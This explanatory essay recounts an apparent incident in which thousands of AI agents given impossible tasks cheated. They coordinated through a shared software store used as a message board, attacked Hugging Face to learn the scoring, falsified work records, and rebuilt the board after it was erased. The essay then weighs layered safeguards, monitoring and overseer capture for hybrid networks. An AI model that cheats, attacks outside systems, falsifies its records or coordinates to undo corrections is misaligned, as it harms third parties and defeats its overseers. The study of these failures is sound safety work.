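OpenAI had assigned cybersecurity tasks to tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be cut off from one another. For roughly a third of the target programs, the task was impossible to complete as instructed. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. One discovered that it could leave messages for others in a shared software store, which about 1,200 agents then used as a message board. Roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly hoping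 to learn how the test was scored.

Text was enough for the agents to organise themselves. They sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, or about 58 each. Many office workers send at least that many, though some of the agents' files were long. One agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. This supports the view that slow channels don't prevent capable agents from thinking together.

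Four events tested how well such a group could carry on, though only the first and last were clearly attempts to restrict it:

| Event | What followed |
|---|---|
| On 6 July OpenAI replaced the software store, which erased an earlier message board | By 8 July agents in a new round of tests had started another |
| The agent that began the main board met a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget | It handed over its notes, and the newcomer expanded the project |
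| Early on 12 July many agents stopped at once, including the attack's main coordinators | Activity fell sharply |
| On 13 July Hugging Face locked out those that remained | They lost their access |

The return of the message board clearly shows how a group's ordinary workings can undo a correction. The new agents did not need any memory of the old board, because they had the same kind of impossible tasks and a similar shared store, and the agent that began the main board seems to have found the method for itself. Critch's account predicts this. The group slowed far more when it suddenly lost many agents at once. Wijk and colleagues think that some unexpected outside process probably ended those runs, and that the group's disappointing results also contributed to the fall in activity. The investigators studied events only up to 13 July, and agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued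 after that.

Many of the messages were in abbreviated English that anyone could have read. But reading 70,000 of them at 20 seconds each would take one person nearly ten working weeks, and the investigators had six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read for them, at a cost of about $400,000, and they warn that these agents made mistakes. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity under investigation. The channel was readable, as Ngo had hoped, which was extremely useful afterwards but gave no protection while nobody was reading it.

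Agents also tried to influence the overseer. The agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the records of their work, and many looked for ways to falsify those records. At least 7 per cent of the records contained small falsified passages, all of them obvious tests. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

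During the main phase of the attack, more than nine in ten of the 533 agents active on the board took part. The LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, quotes one that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Among 533 employees, many more would probably refuse, if only because they could go to prison. A reader of that version criticised OpenAI's terms for the investigation, which let the company remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, apart from cases they mark in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

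The incident is weaker evidence about networks of people and narrow tools. An agent could join in only if it realised that its task was impossible, saw that a software store could carry messages, understood a stranger's request and decided to help. The insurer's forecasting tool can do none of this, and it would still only produce forecasts if it shared a folder with the company's other three tools.

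The drafting tool may be different. OpenAI gave each agent one job and meant to isolate it, so in one sense every agent had a narrow role. The agents could act outside those roles because the underlying model was general and the isolation was imperfect. If the drafting tool is also a general model, its supplier could loosen its restrictions in an update without the insurer noticing.

### Safeguards for a network of people

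*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of protection for large groups of AI agents: the design of the market in which they trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and external regulation. The layers are designed for groups in which nearly every member is software. Several of the measures also apply to networks made up largely of people, and some originated in such networks.

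| Measure | How it would work for AI agents | How well it suits people and narrow tools |
|---|---|---|
| Insulation | Agents trade inside a controlled environment with guarded exits | Poorly, since staff go home and talk to whom they like |
| Circuit breakers | Software slows or halts activity when risk indicators jump | Well for fast tools, badly for slow drift |
| Charges for harm | Agents pay when they burden others | Well, as with taxes on pollution |
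| Reliable stopping | Overseers can halt an agent and everything it has delegated | Well for tools, only partly for people |
| Hidden checks | Overseers change the warning signs and keep them secret | Well, as in financial audits |
| Liability | The law treats a group of agents as one responsible body | Very well, since company law already does this |

Baseline agent safety carries over least. It includes training each agent to behave as people want and inspecting its internal workings, and employers can't do either to staff. They can instruct staff, check their references and dismiss them, but these are much weaker tools. However, most people already have a conscience and fear prison.

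According to the paper, overseers who want to stop an agent reliably must be able to switch it off and must also keep track of any work it has passed on to others. Otherwise, that work will continue without the agent. The insurer's old price table is an example of this problem. An inspector who switched off the pricing tool would have to find every spreadsheet, letter and target that still contained its results.

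Monitoring would have to account for members who learn where the limits are. If the regulator investigates any renewal increase above 10 per cent, an insurer may soon have many increases of 9.9 per cent, perhaps because its pricing tool selects the increases that cause the least trouble. The paper therefore recommends warning signs that change and that participants in the market can't see. Monitoring people also has a drawback that monitoring software doesn't. A company that secretly watches all its employees' messages may catch more mistakes but also deter employees from reporting them.

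Adding more AI monitors may not help much if they share a weakness. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that the person overseeing them can mistake their joint failure for agreement.

Liability is probably the most useful measure for hybrid networks, because it deals directly with the problem of many hands. If the insurer is liable for the pricing tool, the letter and the hiring policy, a court doesn't have to decide which of them did the damage, and the insurer has a reason to find out. This works only within one company. Leaded petrol involved many companies that were each behaving normally, and the remedy was a rule that bound all of them.

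Each of the four layers is meant to catch problems that the others miss. If each misses 30 per cent of problems, independently of the others, less than 1 per cent (0.3⁴) get past all four. But if 10 per cent of problems come with false records that mislead every layer, at least that share will get through, however many layers there are. The paper acknowledges that its defence depends on the layers failing for different reasons.

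Capture of the overseer is the most worrying shared cause. According to the paper itself, its scheme needs some central body to enforce it, and a powerful company or group of agents could take control of that body and turn the safeguards off. A network of people can do this without breaking into anything, by paying for the research, hiring the inspectors when they retire and supplying the software they use. If the regulator checked the insurer's prices with a tool from the same supplier, trained on the insurer's own records, it would be relying on the insurer much as health officials once relied on Kehoe.
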